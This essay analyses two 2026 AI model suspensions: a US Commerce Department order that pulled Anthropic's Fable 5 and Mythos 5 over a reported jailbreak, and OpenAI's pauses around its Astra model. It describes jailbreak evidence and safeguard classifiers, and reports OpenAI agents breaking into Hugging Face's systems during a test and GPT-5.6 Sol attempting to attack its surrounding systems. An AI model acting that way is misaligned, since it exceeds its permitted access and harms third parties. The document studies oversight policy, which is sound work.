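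At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic ninety minutes to withdraw both models. The company did not, and soon after 5 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

An order about foreigners had this effect because, under American export rules, giving a foreign national access to a technology can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties.

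Export law was poorly suited to a worry about hackers. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not. A body with a clear legal power to suspend a model would not have needed to involve nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), adds that the department had long held that remote access to software is not an export. A customer soon sued to overturn the order.

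### The evidence and the reasons given

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. It said the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, one that gets past the safeguards for a particular kind of request. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had also read a report that it took to be the basis of the order, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything the report showed.

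If this is right, the government had very weak evidence of danger. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. Suppose testers find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of models with a serious gap in their safeguards and in 80% of models without one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so finding a narrow jailbreak raises a 1% probability of danger only to 1.2%, which is below even the 1.6% needed for a pause in the base case. If testers found universal jailbreaks in 50% and 2% of the same models, respectively, finding one would raise the probability from 1% to 20%.

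The two sides disagreed about which kind of jailbreak this was. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Officials told Politico they felt they had "proof" of a national security concern, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

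Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If that was true, it would have justified acting within hours. But it was unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

Officials also blamed the company's attitude. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Ten days before the order, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. Sources told FOX Business that Anthropic knew its release would be the scheme's first test case. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything and says its executives were in touch with the White House within fifteen minutes.

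A developer that dismisses a warning may well be slow to fix the next fault, so its attitude is some evidence about the risk, but much weaker evidence about whether this jailbreak was dangerous. An order meant to make a company take officials seriously needs a different justification from one meant to prevent an attack. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

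In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. The government has not publicly identified a specific threat, so outsiders can't check his account.

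The government may have thought the models too dangerous before it heard about any jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Officials with that view would hardly need evidence from Amazon to act. Their view supports checking every such model before release, as with training runs whose prior risk is already above the threshold.

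Most outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic on the jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the model had only done work that defenders need. More than eighty security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Few of them are likely to have seen the report, so their letter is weaker evidence than her assessment.

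*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, is more critical of Anthropic. The company had warned for months that its model was unusually dangerous, then argued that the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. Both claims can be true if the jailbreak gave access only to the model's ordinary abilities. Still, officials who had listened to the warnings had some reason to want more than the company's assurance.

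### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Restoring the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if the government worried mainly about who was using the model. It was still unclear at that point how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

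Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the review. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models, and several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic's account of that judgement is public. If it is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that had led to the order. They may also have thought the gap was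 worth closing, since strong safeguards can still have a weak point.

The most useful test would have been to try Amazon's tasks on a few other models, since Anthropic had said on the first day that they could do the same things. This did not require a pause, and testers could probably have done it within a day or two, though not in ninety minutes. There would have been little reason to shut down Fable 5 alone if the other models had succeeded, and the department would have had much better evidence for its order if they had failed.

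Training the classifier took longer, and attackers could have used the jailbreak in the meantime if Fable 5 had stayed online. But Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all security-related requests to that model for two weeks and kept the rest of the service running. This would have meant relying on classifiers that had just let a jailbreak through, so the government might reasonably have refused. Nothing public shows whether anyone considered this option.

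When Lutnick withdrew the order, he cited his officials' evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The German broadcaster DW reports that he also wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose the controls.

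Anthropic's list of commitments is more detailed. The company promised to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing capacity for joint research, and agreed to work towards a common industry standard. These may be good policies, but most concern future models and could not have made Fable 5 safer on 30 June.

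The new classifier was relevant evidence, but bargaining clearly also played a part in the result. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Amodei helped reduce friction by taking a hands-off role while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. Who attended the meetings should not matter if the decision depends only on test results.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that an expiry date would have kept the order from becoming an "open-ended bargaining chip". It suggests thirty days, with renewal only on new evidence. Fable 5 returned after nineteen days, so that limit would not have brought it back sooner. Even a three-week limit would have expired on 3 July, two days after the model returned. An expiry date would mainly have affected the negotiations, because Anthropic could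 have waited for the order to lapse instead of making commitments. The government would still have had other ways to pressure the company.

The think tank also wants officials to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a widely used model. This would rule out acting on preliminary evidence. The standard is reasonable for a product that people already depend on, but supporters of provisional pauses want officials to be able to act before harm begins.

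### The cost of the suspension

Nobody has published an estimate of the total loss. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and they all lost it without warning, including security staff who used it for defence. Politicians in France and Britain saw the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. The shutdown also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government.

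Some of the damage may have outlasted the order. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how much harm to expect. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, published one forecaster's estimate that lifting the order would undo half to three-quarters of the damage to Anthropic's downside prospects. Though only a forecast, this fits the idea that an announcement alone does some harm that a quick end does not repair.

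Recalling a popular product probably does more damage than pausing a training run. If the suspension caused a loss of 40 units instead of 5, the department should not have acted unless the probability of danger was at least 8.9%, even if half the loss from missing a real danger would have come before the review ended. A second-hand account of a narrow jailbreak would rarely raise the probability that high.

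### OpenAI's summer of pauses

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, for two reasons. In July, during a test of hacking ability, some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week later and that Astra was not involved.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. These pauses are only a loose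 test of the argument for provisional pauses, because they gave OpenAI time to improve its security after a breach, not to find out whether a suspicious model was dangerous.

The second reason was Astra itself. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

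The announcement was based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. OpenAI then paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still paused.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind this decision. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it built working attacks on a well-protected browser and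 operating system.

The newer flaws and the expert tests make it unlikely that Astra was repeating memorised answers, so the evidence is much stronger than "cannot rule out". But OpenAI does not say when it ran each test, and some of these results may have led to the August announcement. Nothing in its account suggests that the pause produced the finding. Testers learned what Astra could do by running it, which they could do whether or not other work was paused, so this part of the case looks more like a review without a pause.

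The stricter security may also have mattered because a review can itself cause the harm that reviewers fear, as the Hugging Face breach during a test showed. The worked example leaves out this risk. If reviewing a dangerous model carried a one in five chance of setting off the whole loss, the review would add about 9 units of expected loss at p = 5%, nearly twice the loss from the pause. In that case, it makes sense to stop tests until they can run safely, even though this delays the results.

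OpenAI released Astra two days after its abilities were confirmed, rather than imposing a definitive halt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful hacking, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these could also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI treated the danger as depending on the safeguards as well as the model, whereas in the worked example a run is either dangerous or harmless. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

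These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided how good the results had to be. It also had a valuable product waiting. An outside reviewer might have reached the same decision, but would have had less to gain from it.

OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure. The new monitoring is a lasting expense, using computing capacity equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. It also includes something like a very small provisional pause. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have thirty minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The argument for provisional pauses is most convincing at this scale, because interrupting one task does so little damage that weak evidence is plainly enough to justify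 it.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Astra, from 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | Amazon's report, passed on in phone calls | OpenAI's own early tests and expert opinions |
| What stopped | All use of both models | Internal work that did not meet new security requirements |
| Length | 18 days until the order ended | 25 days until the Critical finding, with no single end date |
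| Known cost | Lost access for all users, with no agreed total | Delays to research, with no published figure |
| What the review added | A new classifier and tests of weaker models | Strong evidence of Critical ability and tests of safeguards |
| Who decided on lifting | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI |
| Basis for lifting | New safeguards and negotiated commitments | OpenAI's judgement that its requirements were met |

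The Commerce Department shut down two models completely on weaker evidence than OpenAI had when it stopped only particular tasks. If weak evidence justifies only measures that cause little disruption, this is the wrong way round. OpenAI could stop particular tasks because it controlled its own systems and knew what each one did. The department had an export law, which could not be aimed at a single kind of request. Whether a short pause causes little disruption therefore depends partly on whether the body ordering it has the legal powers and technical knowledge to stop only what needs stopping.

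Both halts ended within weeks, even though the people who imposed them also decided when to lift them. This is weak evidence against the fear that reviewers will keep halts in place too long. However, both developers were rich and had many customers waiting, and the government wanted American companies to stay ahead. A smaller developer might have waited much longer. The reviewers may also have given in too easily, and outsiders can't tell whether either release was a mistake.

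OpenAI defined the Critical level before it tested Astra, so everyone could see what the later tests were supposed to establish. An oversight body could do the same, but the department had no public standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners only after the dispute. They propose to score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first of these, and officials with such a standard could have learned this before sending the letter.
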